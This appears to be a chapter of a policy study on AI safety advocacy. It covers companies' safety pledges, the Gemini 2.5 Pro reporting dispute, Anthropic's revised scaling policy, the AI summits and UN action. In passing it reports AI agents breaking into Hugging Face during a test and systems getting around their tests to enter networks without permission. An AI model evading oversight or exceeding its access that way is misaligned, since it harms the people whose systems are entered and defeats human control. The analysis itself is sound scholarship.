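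Powerful actors can also withdraw their support. Kasten helped environmentalists for his own reasons and could have stopped when those no longer applied. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months because the next president could revoke it. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have been harder to remove because changing them requires agreement between the Parliament and the national governments. Even so, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the EU adopted a delay in 2026. Britain kept its institute after the change of government in 2024 but replaced "safety" with "security" in its name.

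Elections are the most predictable way for advocates to lose powerful allies, as one campaign in the forum post shows. The Conservative Environment Network spent years building a group of more than 130 Conservative MPs, over a third of the party's members in the Commons. After the 2024 election, it had 49. ControlAI has fewer supporters, but they come from parties on both sides of the House, so a change of government would not remove most of them at once.

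## Accountability: holding governments and companies to their promises

Advocates who lose a powerful ally can still use what that ally promised in public. Keck and Sikkink call this accountability politics. Governments often sign declarations because signing is easy and quietens critics for a while. But critics can then publicise every failure to meet the standard the government accepted, as Orlov's group did with the Helsinki Accords. They can show that a government broke its promise to stop torture without having to persuade anyone that torture is wrong.

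Holding governments and companies to their promises ought to suit AI safety groups, because anyone can check whether a company published a report, even though experts dispute how dangerous the models are. The tactic works only if the pledge is specific enough that a breach would be clear, outsiders can see what the target does afterwards, and the target cares about being embarrassed.

### The promises on record

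AI safety groups have had three main sets of promises to work with.

| Promise | Date | Who promised | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier AI Safety Commitments** | May 2024 | Sixteen companies at the Seoul summit, and others later | Whether a company has a published framework and explains who tested its models |
| **Companies' own safety frameworks** | From September 2023 | Anthropic, then eleven others | Whether a company follows its rules or rewrites them |
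| **Binding rules for the most powerful models** | June 2024 | Britain's Labour Party, before it won the general election | Whether ministers introduce a bill |

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists signatories including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

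The companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. If they could not keep a model's risk below that level, they would not develop or deploy it. They would publish a framework explaining their approach by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to be transparent with the public about how they were doing this, and to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders took part in assessing the risks.

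The framework was the only promise with a deadline, so it is the easiest to check. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, count twelve companies with such frameworks in early 2026, so at least four of the original sixteen apparently had none a year after the deadline. Z.ai still had no published framework in June 2026. This looks like a clear breach, but it attracted far less attention than a dispute over how quickly Google published a report.

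### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Two weeks later Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised this kind of reporting at Seoul, and before that to the White House and under a G7 code of conduct. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said that the release was "experimental" and that a report would come with the full launch. But Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

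Twenty-two days after the release, Google published a short model card, a document describing the model and its tests. On 28 April it added 17 pages of detail and reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. It said outside testers had taken part but did not name them.

Volunteers from PauseAI UK emailed their MPs about the case, and on 29 August the group published its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), in which 60 parliamentarians called the release "a troubling breach of trust". They asked Google DeepMind to count any publicly accessible model as deployed, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and say which governments and outside groups had tested each model, and when.

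The list has since grown to 63 names. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) described the original signatories as UK lawmakers, which is accurate but flattering to the campaign. Only 14 of the 63 sat in the House of Commons. Another 22 sat in the Lords, including two bishops, and 27 belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

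Google told TIME it was keeping its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous checks by the UK AI Security Institute and others. It also named three outside testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google had earlier failed to answer a journalist who asked whether it had shared the model with governments. It now said it had given the institute access, but only after the release.

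Whether Google broke its word depends on which promise is meant. The charge that it reported late is the weakest, because the Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on a model. On testing, Google's best defence was that it had run its own tests before the release and that the companies had promised to use independent evaluators only "as appropriate". The complaint about outside testers is much stronger, because Google had promised to explain their role and took five months to name any. The letter, or a reporter's question about it, led to a disclosure that ordinary press enquiries had not produced. TIME reported no promise of a timetable.

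The government was less helpful to the campaign. In July, before the letter, a member of Parliament asked ministers to assess whether Google had complied. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that its institute was discussing safety frameworks with every major developer, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025).

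xAI had a worse record than Google. When the letter appeared, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said the group had picked Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The choice made sense, since British politicians had more standing to complain about a company based in their capital, but it left xAI out of the letter.

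### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute compares companies more systematically, and has published report cards on their safety practices since November 2024. The July edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company policies, research and news reports, and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and "existential safety", meaning plans for keeping control of very capable systems. The institute publishes the average grades but keeps each reviewer's marks confidential.

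| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| **OpenAI** | C+ | C | D+ | Yes |
| **Google DeepMind** | C | C | D | Yes |
| **Meta** | D | D+ | F | Yes |
| **Z.ai** | D | D− | F | Yes |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D− | D− | F | No |
| **xAI** | D | F | F | No |
| **DeepSeek** | D | F | F | No |
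| **Mistral** | Not graded | F | F | No |

The institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies. Its president, Max Tegmark, was more diplomatic in 2024, saying that the purpose was "not to shame anybody", as IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety* reported. The first edition gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C, and failed Meta.

Tegmark told Axios in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the Index was already affecting discussions inside companies, and that hardly any had wanted to take part at first. Participation is probably the best evidence that some companies care about their grades. It also shows that the companies with the lowest marks care least, because the five that answered the questionnaire are the five with the highest marks. Those five may have scored higher partly because answering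 let them supply evidence in their own favour.

The grades are weaker evidence of influence. Only Meta's improved, and Meta had another reason to do better, since legal deadlines were approaching in the EU and the United States and several companies were publishing fuller safety frameworks as a result. Four other companies' grades fell. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models approached certain dangers.

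The grades also depend on who the reviewers are. The panel included Krueger, who had the idea for the 2023 extinction statement, and Russell, whose research centre helped to organise the Red Lines campaign. Axios noted that several of the reviewers share the institute's worries about advanced AI. Mistral complained to Axios that the Index penalises open models, which let customers add the safety controls they need. Mistral's objection to the choice of indicators is fair, but its lack of a safety framework would lower its grade under almost any scheme.

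### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic, the company with the best grade, is the hardest case for accountability politics. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, which matched the safeguards a model needed to how dangerous its abilities were. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to protect it better against misuse and theft. Anthropic would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time.

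On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released a third version of the policy without the pause pledge. The company still promises some safeguards whatever its rivals do, including its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It now lists the more demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It has also added nonbinding public goals for safety and a risk report every three to six months.

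Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation.
- One company could not meet the strictest security requirements alone.

These stemmed from the same worry about careless rivals that had motivated the Red Lines organisers. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

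Critics called this a broken promise, although a footnote in Anthropic's original policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor that was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic still let people believe the pledge was binding, and that some readers lost trust in the company as a result.

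They disliked the new policy at first, then came to prefer it on balance. They thought that keeping the pledge and using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to play down the danger of its models, and that it was better to admit the limits. They still worried that other companies would weaken their own rules and cite Anthropic as the excuse. They also argued that a company which thinks nobody can act safely alone should lobby harder for regulation.

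A strict pledge is most useful to campaigners when its conditions are plain, but a company that must pause at a certain threshold has an incentive to conclude that its model falls just short of it. This temptation is a problem for accountability politics generally. Outsiders would need their own access to the model to check the company's conclusion. Anthropic could also rewrite its policy on its own, whereas the Soviet government could not amend the Helsinki Accords without the other signatories.

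In response, dozens of protesters from a group called Stop the AI Race gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 21 March, then went on to OpenAI and xAI, as Campbell (2026) reported in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*. They wanted each chief executive to promise to pause if all the others did, a demand that went beyond restoring the old pledge and addressed Anthropic's objection to stopping alone.

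The Future of Life Institute's reviewers asked Anthropic to restore the pledge. By July the company had updated the policy four more times, and the latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Amodei's call in September for companies to slow down together was closer to the protesters' demand, but it followed from what Anthropic had been arguing since February, so the protesters can't claim much credit for it.

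### A promise without a date

The British government's pledge is clear but hard to enforce. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. During the campaign Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, said he would require leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, TIME noted, ministers had reportedly delayed their plans in order to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach.

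ControlAI built its parliamentary campaign around this promise, but ministers could always reply that the rules were still coming. The manifesto gave no date, and more than two years later the Commons business committee was still listing the powers the government lacked. Campaigners can probably embarrass a government more easily over a missed deadline than over an open-ended delay.

Other governments have promised even less that advocates can hold them to. In summit declarations, governments mostly express a shared concern and agree to keep cooperating. The PauseAI supporters who emailed their representatives before the New Delhi summit could therefore urge them to act but seldom point to a broken promise. Nobody appears to have traced any government's position at New Delhi to the emails.

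### Company leaders' warnings in court

American campaigners have also turned to the courts. On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. According to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), they asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case.

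The companies had not promised to stop building such models, so the plaintiffs relied on what their leaders had said about the danger. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), named after one of the four, they cite:

- Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and that there would be great companies in the meantime;
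- Amodei's estimate in 2025 of a roughly 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly";
- Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon";
- a statement by Anthropic, in a share-offering document filed two days before the suit, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

These statements vary in weight. Altman's remark is eleven years old and sounds at least half joking, whereas a company can face legal action for misleading investors in a share-offering document. Together the statements help show that the defendants knew of the risk, which is different from showing that they broke a promise. In 2023 the extinction warning gained authority because the heads of AI companies signed it. The plaintiffs are now using similar statements against the companies.

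The legal argument relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs sue over business practices that violate other laws. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. The nonprofits say the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computers, and they point to AI agents that had broken into outside systems that year. Private plaintiffs must also have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they meet this requirement because they had to divert resources from other work, an argument California's Supreme Court accepted from a doctors' association in 2023.

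The companies did not immediately comment, and a day after the filing no court had ruled. A state judge seems unlikely to halt the research of five large companies under a general business statute while Congress and the state legislature are debating the same question. But the suit could succeed in smaller ways. For instance, the plaintiffs could obtain internal safety documents if a judge lets the case proceed far enough. An order against all five companies would partly meet Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, though it would not bind Chinese developers.

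If courts treat company leaders' candid statements as evidence, those leaders may become less candid. Executives can easily stop giving interviews about extinction. The law makes it harder for them to leave a serious risk out of a share-offering document, so it may preserve some of the admissions these cases depend on.

### Do voluntary pledges delay laws?

Some campaigners think that voluntary pledges do more harm than good, because a government under pressure can point to them instead of legislating. The Seoul summit provides some evidence for this. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release, but by late April 2024 three had reportedly not yet given the British institute that access. *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that when Computer Weekly asked the government about mandatory rules, officials replied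 that the new voluntary agreements "speak for themselves". President Trump has likewise preferred to let companies police themselves, most recently through a voluntary accord in September 2026.

Defenders reply that pledges let companies and officials try out rules that legislators can later adopt. Anthropic says frameworks like its own informed the frontier AI laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice. The company has an interest in saying so, but Williams and Freund agree that the frameworks served as a foundation for all three. Legislators found it easier to require what a dozen companies were already doing than to create a new duty that the industry could call unworkable.

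The timing suggests that both sides are partly right. The EU agreed its AI Act before the Seoul summit, so the pledges made there cannot have delayed it, and they later helped fill in the details. California's legislators wanted a law and passed one in 2025. British ministers had promised a law after Seoul and did not produce it, but their wish to stay close to Washington explains the delay at least as well as the pledges do. Voluntary commitments seem to help governments that already want to legislate and to give reluctant ones a respectable excuse for delay.

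The reply is also weak because California's law, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, lets them change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons. A company that would face a penalty for breaking its rules can therefore generally avoid one by lowering them and explaining why. Anthropic's critics would still have had to rely on embarrassing the company. The EU's regulators have more power because they can judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate as well as whether it kept its word.

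## The summits and how far the network's influence reached

Getting a promise out of a government is an achievement even if the government later breaks it, because a few years earlier it might have denied that there was a problem. Keck and Sikkink count five kinds of influence, roughly from the easiest to the hardest:

1. The network creates an issue and gets it onto the public and official agenda.
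2. States and international organisations change what they say about it, for instance by signing a declaration.
3. They change their procedures, by setting up a committee, a reporting duty or regular consultation with NGOs.
4. The target changes its policy. It may be a government, an international body or a company such as Nestlé, which activists pressed over its marketing of baby milk.
5. Governments and others behave differently.

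Policy and behaviour are easy to confuse. In Keck and Sikkink's example of Sarawak, in Malaysian Borneo, timber companies may not follow official logging policy if nobody enforces it.

They call these stages rather than types because they think each makes the next more likely. Attention pushes governments to take a position, and a government that has taken one is easier to embarrass. If it claims to protect forest reserves, for example, campaigners can accuse it of neglecting them. New procedures then give campaigners regular contact with officials, and sometimes let them argue their case within institutions instead of protesting outside. This is only a tendency, and a target can return to an earlier stage.

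The scheme assumes one target, but an AI summit has dozens, and they may be at different stages. The summit series is itself a result, because governments had no regular meeting on advanced AI before 2023. Sikkink noted that many activists aim, in the long run, to remake the institutions open to them. On that view, a new summit counts as a change of procedure even before anyone signs an agreement.

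### Bletchley Park

Britain kept the first summit's subject narrow. On 4 September 2023 the UK government published five objectives, starting with a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action. The others were to set up a process for international collaboration, identify safety measures for individual organisations, find areas for joint research, and show the good that safe AI could do.

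The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) has 46 names under "academia and civil society". At least seven belonged to the AI safety field: the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London and Concordia AI in Beijing. Two more appear among the companies: Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Conjecture, the London firm of Connor Leahy, who later joined ControlAI. This was a large presence for a field of a few hundred people.

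The summit's participant list includes no trade unions. The Trades Union Congress, Open Rights Group and Connected by Data coordinated a letter of protest to Sunak from more than 100 organisations. The signatories said that he had marginalised the people most affected by AI, according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). As quoted by UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, they called the summit "a closed-door event" that dwelt on speculation about remote risks. The complaint about unions was accurate, but the list did include some critics of the focus on extinction risk, such as the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, which both work on present harms.

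Sikkink judges how open an institution is by its formal and informal rules for taking part. NGOs can apply for consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council, and some may speak at its meetings, whereas the World Trade Organization had no such provision when she wrote. The AI summits have no standing rules for taking part, formal or informal. Each host draws up its own guest list, so a group invited one year may not be invited the next.

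The governments did adopt some of the field's language. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They also referred to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment is the field's term for making a system pursue the aims its makers intended. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the declaration, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Kenya. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

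The Bletchley Declaration did not mention extinction. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, one reader graded the wording "maybe B+", noted that it did not go as far as an AI takeover, and was more impressed by the number and importance of the signatories. A minister told the UK Parliament in a written statement that the signatories represented a majority of the world's population and economy.

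Some accounts of the summit claim more than the governments agreed to. *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) credits Britain with getting 28 governments, including China, to commit to testing advanced models before release. In their declaration, the governments said only that developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about their plans. A smaller group, without China, separately agreed with companies on testing. Cuéllar, who ran the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, at the time, says its staff argued for such a testing commitment, an international panel of scientists, and an AI institute. All three appeared in some form. He had an interest in describing the summit as a success, but the overlap suggests that outside advisers influenced the agenda as well as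 attending.

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute. The participating governments backed a scientific report on AI safety led by Bengio and agreed to meet next in South Korea and France.

### Seoul

South Korea, which hosted the second meeting jointly with Britain, added innovation and inclusivity to safety as aims. The official title of the leaders' session on 21 May 2024 was "Building on the AI Safety Summit: towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future". Organisers asked some participants to report on how they were keeping their Bletchley commitments, a modest form of the accountability that advocates wanted.

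The leaders met by video, and only ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the longer *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories, while Brazil, Ireland and China had signed at Bletchley but were not on the ministers' list.

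The ministers were more specific about severe risks than the governments at Bletchley. According to eNCA's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit*, their examples were a model that helps people outside governments to make or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model that could "evade human oversight", for instance by getting around its safeguards. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that they had also agreed to work on thresholds for such risks. These would set how dangerous a model must be before somebody has to act, so this was the closest any summit came to the frontier rules that Anderljung and colleagues had proposed. The safety pledges that companies made the same week went further than the governments' pledges.

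The meetings in Seoul were smaller, and AI safety groups are harder to find among the participants. PauseAI supporters protested in several countries the week before. The field influenced the summit mostly through documents, including an interim version of Bengio's report.

Leaders also signed an annex on research, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). It led to a network of national institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November.

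### Paris

France invited far more people to its AI Action Summit of 10–11 February 2025 and widened the subject. The summit, which Macron chaired with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, covered public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance, with safety included under trust. Macron used the occasion to attract private investment in French AI, and announced €109 billion of it on the eve of the meeting.

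About sixty countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, but did not mention catastrophic harm, loss of control, or the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul to work on. The danger they pledged to keep addressing was to the integrity of information.

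The United States and Britain refused to sign and gave different reasons. Vice-President Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill a new industry. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Taken at face value, Britain was complaining that the French had said too little about danger. British critics suspected that ministers simply wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington, and the government's later reluctance to legislate makes the suspicion reasonable. Britain signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it was not boycotting the meeting.

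Researchers who worried about severe risks had some presence in Paris but little influence on the summit's main text. Bengio's full report was ready for the summit, and several groups held their own events in the city that week. Amodei, whose company had been on the Bletchley guest list, called Paris a missed opportunity because governments had not addressed the risks urgently enough. Unions and rights groups had called Bletchley a missed opportunity too, but for nearly the opposite reason.

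The largest new body was Current AI, a foundation that started with $400 million to support public-interest AI projects, such as open datasets. It does not test models for dangerous abilities.

### New Delhi

India presented the AI Impact Summit of February 2026 as the first of the series in the global South. The summit focused mainly on how poorer countries could get computing power, data, skills and useful products from an industry based mostly in the United States and China. One of its seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI.

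About ninety governments and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including the United States, Britain and China. They described secure and trustworthy AI as a foundation for economic and social benefits and referred to industry's voluntary measures, but did not mention loss of control. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the meeting that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, but it still endorsed the text. By then, a government could sign without changing anything.

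Neither the Red Lines campaign nor the emails from PauseAI's supporters influenced the declaration. Some AI safety groups still attended the summit, since India allowed hundreds of side events. The summit produced a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI, which countries can use or ignore. Companies also promised to share data about how people use their models and to test them in more languages.

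### From Safety to Action to Impact

The most obvious explanation for the summits' changing names is that AI safety advocates lost influence. The 2023 meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, the next was the AI Seoul Summit, and France and India replaced "Safety" with "Action" and "Impact". Severe risks disappeared from the declarations at about the same time, and by then Trump was president.

The American turn under Trump may well have affected what governments would sign in Paris, but it cannot explain why the summit's name lost the word "Safety". The Seoul Declaration, which leaders signed in May 2024, already mentions "the upcoming AI Action Summit to be held in France", according to the copy at Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. France had therefore dropped "Safety" eight months before Trump took office, in the same week that ministers agreed on the strongest wording the series has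 produced.

Another reading is that a larger and more varied group of countries naturally had wider interests. This is partly right. A ministry that cannot afford the chips to run a model may reasonably put access before loss of control, and the unions and rights groups left out of Bletchley found more of their concerns on the programme in Paris. But a broad membership doesn't prevent governments from talking about catastrophe. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Kenya and South Africa signed a more strongly worded statement in 2026.

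The hosts' aims explain more. Britain wanted to lead on a subject nobody else had claimed. France wanted to attract investment and protect Mistral. India wanted to speak for countries that use AI but do not build the leading models. Each host chose the title, the programme and most of the guests. The wording on severe risks was strong at the two summits Britain hosted or co-hosted and weak at the other two. Four cases are too few to settle the matter, particularly as American policy shifted between the second and third summits, but the date when France named its summit also supports this explanation.

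If this is right, the network had less influence to lose than Bletchley suggested, because it had persuaded only one host government and later hosts had no obligation to it. Keck and Sikkink also warn that a change in what governments say can split a network between insiders and outsiders, or reformers and radicals. In AI the sharper split was between people who feared losing control of future systems and people who objected to present harms, and a gain for one camp at a summit often looked like a loss to the other.

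### Influence on texts and influence on conduct

The table scores each summit on Keck and Sikkink's stages of influence, based on how far participants moved towards what AI safety advocates wanted. The scores are inferences from the record.

| Stage | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agenda** | Strong. Governments met specifically to discuss frontier risks. | Strong. Ministers discussed thresholds for severe risks. | Partial. Safety was one part of a programme on trust, work and culture. | Partial. One of seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI. |
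| **Words** | Strong. Twenty-eight countries and the EU acknowledged possible catastrophic harm. | Strong. Ministers named models that evade human oversight as a severe risk. | Weak. About sixty countries signed a text without catastrophic risk. | Weak. About ninety endorsers left out loss of control. |
| **Procedures** | Strong. Governments agreed to meet again and backed a scientific report. | Strong. Ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on safety science. | Weak. The main new body funds public-interest AI. | Partial. Countries can draw on shared tools for testing, if they wish. |
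| **Policy** | Partial. Two governments announced institutes but did not oblige companies to submit models. | Partial. Companies promised safety frameworks, but governments adopted no thresholds. | None visible. No government appears to have changed its safety policy because of the summit. | Weak. Companies' promises concerned usage data and languages more than severe risks. |
| **Behaviour** | Partial. The British institute tested some models, though companies were slow to give access. | Partial. About a dozen companies have published frameworks, and several have weakened them. | None visible. Two leading governments declined even to sign. | None visible so far. Nobody appears to have traced any change of conduct to the summit. |

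Scores near the top of the table are easier to earn than scores near the bottom. The Seoul ministers' statement was the most specific text on severe risk, but governments never set the thresholds, and because 27 of them shared that job, no one could hold any single government responsible for it. In 2024 it was mostly companies that changed their conduct, and they did so because of a separate pledge they had signed.

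Policy sometimes came before the declarations, and some of the most important changes in conduct owed little to them. Britain had set up its Taskforce six months before Bletchley, and Biden signed his executive order two days before it. For many other countries, such as Rwanda or the Philippines, the declaration may have been their first official position on frontier AI, and little seems to have followed from it. Keck and Sikkink expect targets to move from words to policy, but at the AI summits a few governments that already had a policy persuaded many others to adopt the words.

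The declarations have also given campaigners little to enforce. Campaigners could use the Bletchley Declaration to criticize France or India, which both signed it and later hosted summits that left out its main concern, but neither government had promised anything specific enough to break.

### What outlasted the meetings

Keck and Sikkink expect conferences to build trust between activists, and a conference in one of their cases had a lasting result. Latin American and Caribbean feminists who met in Bogotá in 1981 chose 25 November as a day to protest violence against women, in memory of three sisters murdered in the Dominican Republic in 1960. Groups elsewhere took up the date, and the UN General Assembly adopted it in 1999.

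The Bletchley summit created official ties. Cuéllar thought the relationships formed there mattered about as much as the commitments, because ministers, diplomats, researchers and company heads were often meeting for the first time. That was a reasonable guess a week after the event, but it doesn't show that the relationships lasted. The institutes are better evidence, because their staff have had reasons to stay in touch whatever the summits were called. The AI safety groups on the guest list mostly knew one another already, so the summit resulted from their network more than it helped create it.

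The Paris summit probably did more for the advocates' own network, despite its weak text. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a scholarly body led by Stuart Russell, held its first conference in Paris days before the summit and met there again a year later. AI Safety Connect also started as a side event, and by September 2026 it was working with the Red Lines organisers, whose campaign began in the weeks after the summit. Disappointment with the governments may have encouraged advocates to work together, although the Red Lines organisers gave a different reason for acting.

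The New Delhi summit gave PauseAI's chapters a shared target, and the French group's later kit for the G7 summit suggests that the chapters learned something about campaigning across borders. The 2023 letter had little visible effect. Many of its concerns reappeared in the rights groups' call for a moratorium in September 2026, but there is no evidence that the coalition behind the letter organised the later one.

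The claim about conferences holds in that side events and shared grievances tied advocates together, even where the official meeting gave them little. But those ties did not make the next host more receptive.

### The United Nations takes up the subject

In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which depends on a host's interests. The first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). That is far more countries than endorsed any of the summits' declarations.

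The speech that received most attention in Switzerland was by Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss government, who spoke for about forty countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which defends human rights on the internet. He asked for human-centred AI grounded in human rights, and named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats. Severe risk was not his main theme. He also asked governments to share the process with companies, researchers and civil society, which gave Swissinfo the headline for *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). He wanted the UN to set an example in its own practices.

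By September the mood had changed. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, reports in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) that AI agents broke into Hugging Face over the summer during a test by OpenAI. He also reports that on 21 September the UN's scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". The same day, Finland and Norway led other governments in publishing *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version on the Finnish president's website has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, and the call stayed open for others to join.

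The signatories insisted that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and cited systems that had got around their tests and entered real computer networks without permission. They made three requests:

- companies should develop open safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks;
- governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise;
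- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross certain thresholds of ability.

The last request returns to the thresholds that the Seoul ministers had left unfinished, and would have someone monitor them. No summit declaration had gone as far. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an agency report, described the leaders as urging "binding safety measures", but the call is less binding than that suggests. It asks companies for "mandatory" testing without saying which authority would make it mandatory. The United States, China and Britain were not among the first signatories.

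The next day Guterres, in his farewell address to world leaders, called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, and Macron and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, pressed for stronger controls. Trump rejected any international scheme. On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Amodei, who had signed the extinction warning in 2023, gave the council a milder version of it. He said badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", as AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported.

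The Future of Life Institute described all this as a call to rein in superintelligence, but the leaders who signed the joint text did not use that word. They wrote instead of frontier models and human control, terms that had worked in 2023. Aguirre welcomed their words and asked for much more: licences before companies develop or release a system, criminal liability for executives, a halt to recursive self-improvement, and the exclusion of companies that fail to comply from national markets. Comparing his demands with the leaders' text gives a fair measure of how much of the network's programme had spread.

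On Keck and Sikkink's scale, the September speeches were a clear advance in what states say, and perhaps the start of a new procedure. The network had supplied much of the language and many of the witnesses. But the leaders also cited recent incidents and warnings from executives as well as scientists, and 20 governments probably would not have signed after a summer without them.

### Plans for Geneva

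Switzerland will hold the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, and has again left severe risk out of the title. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". According to BAKOM, the two priorities are using AI for prosperity and progress, and encouraging its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The framework leaves room for new developments, so AI safety groups could use it to raise their concerns if more agents escape before then.

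On 12 August the government appointed Fabiola Gianotti to direct the preparations, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). She ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. Advocates who want an international scientific body for AI often cite CERN as a model, so she may be more receptive to that idea than a trade minister would be. However, her task is to carry out aims the government has already set.

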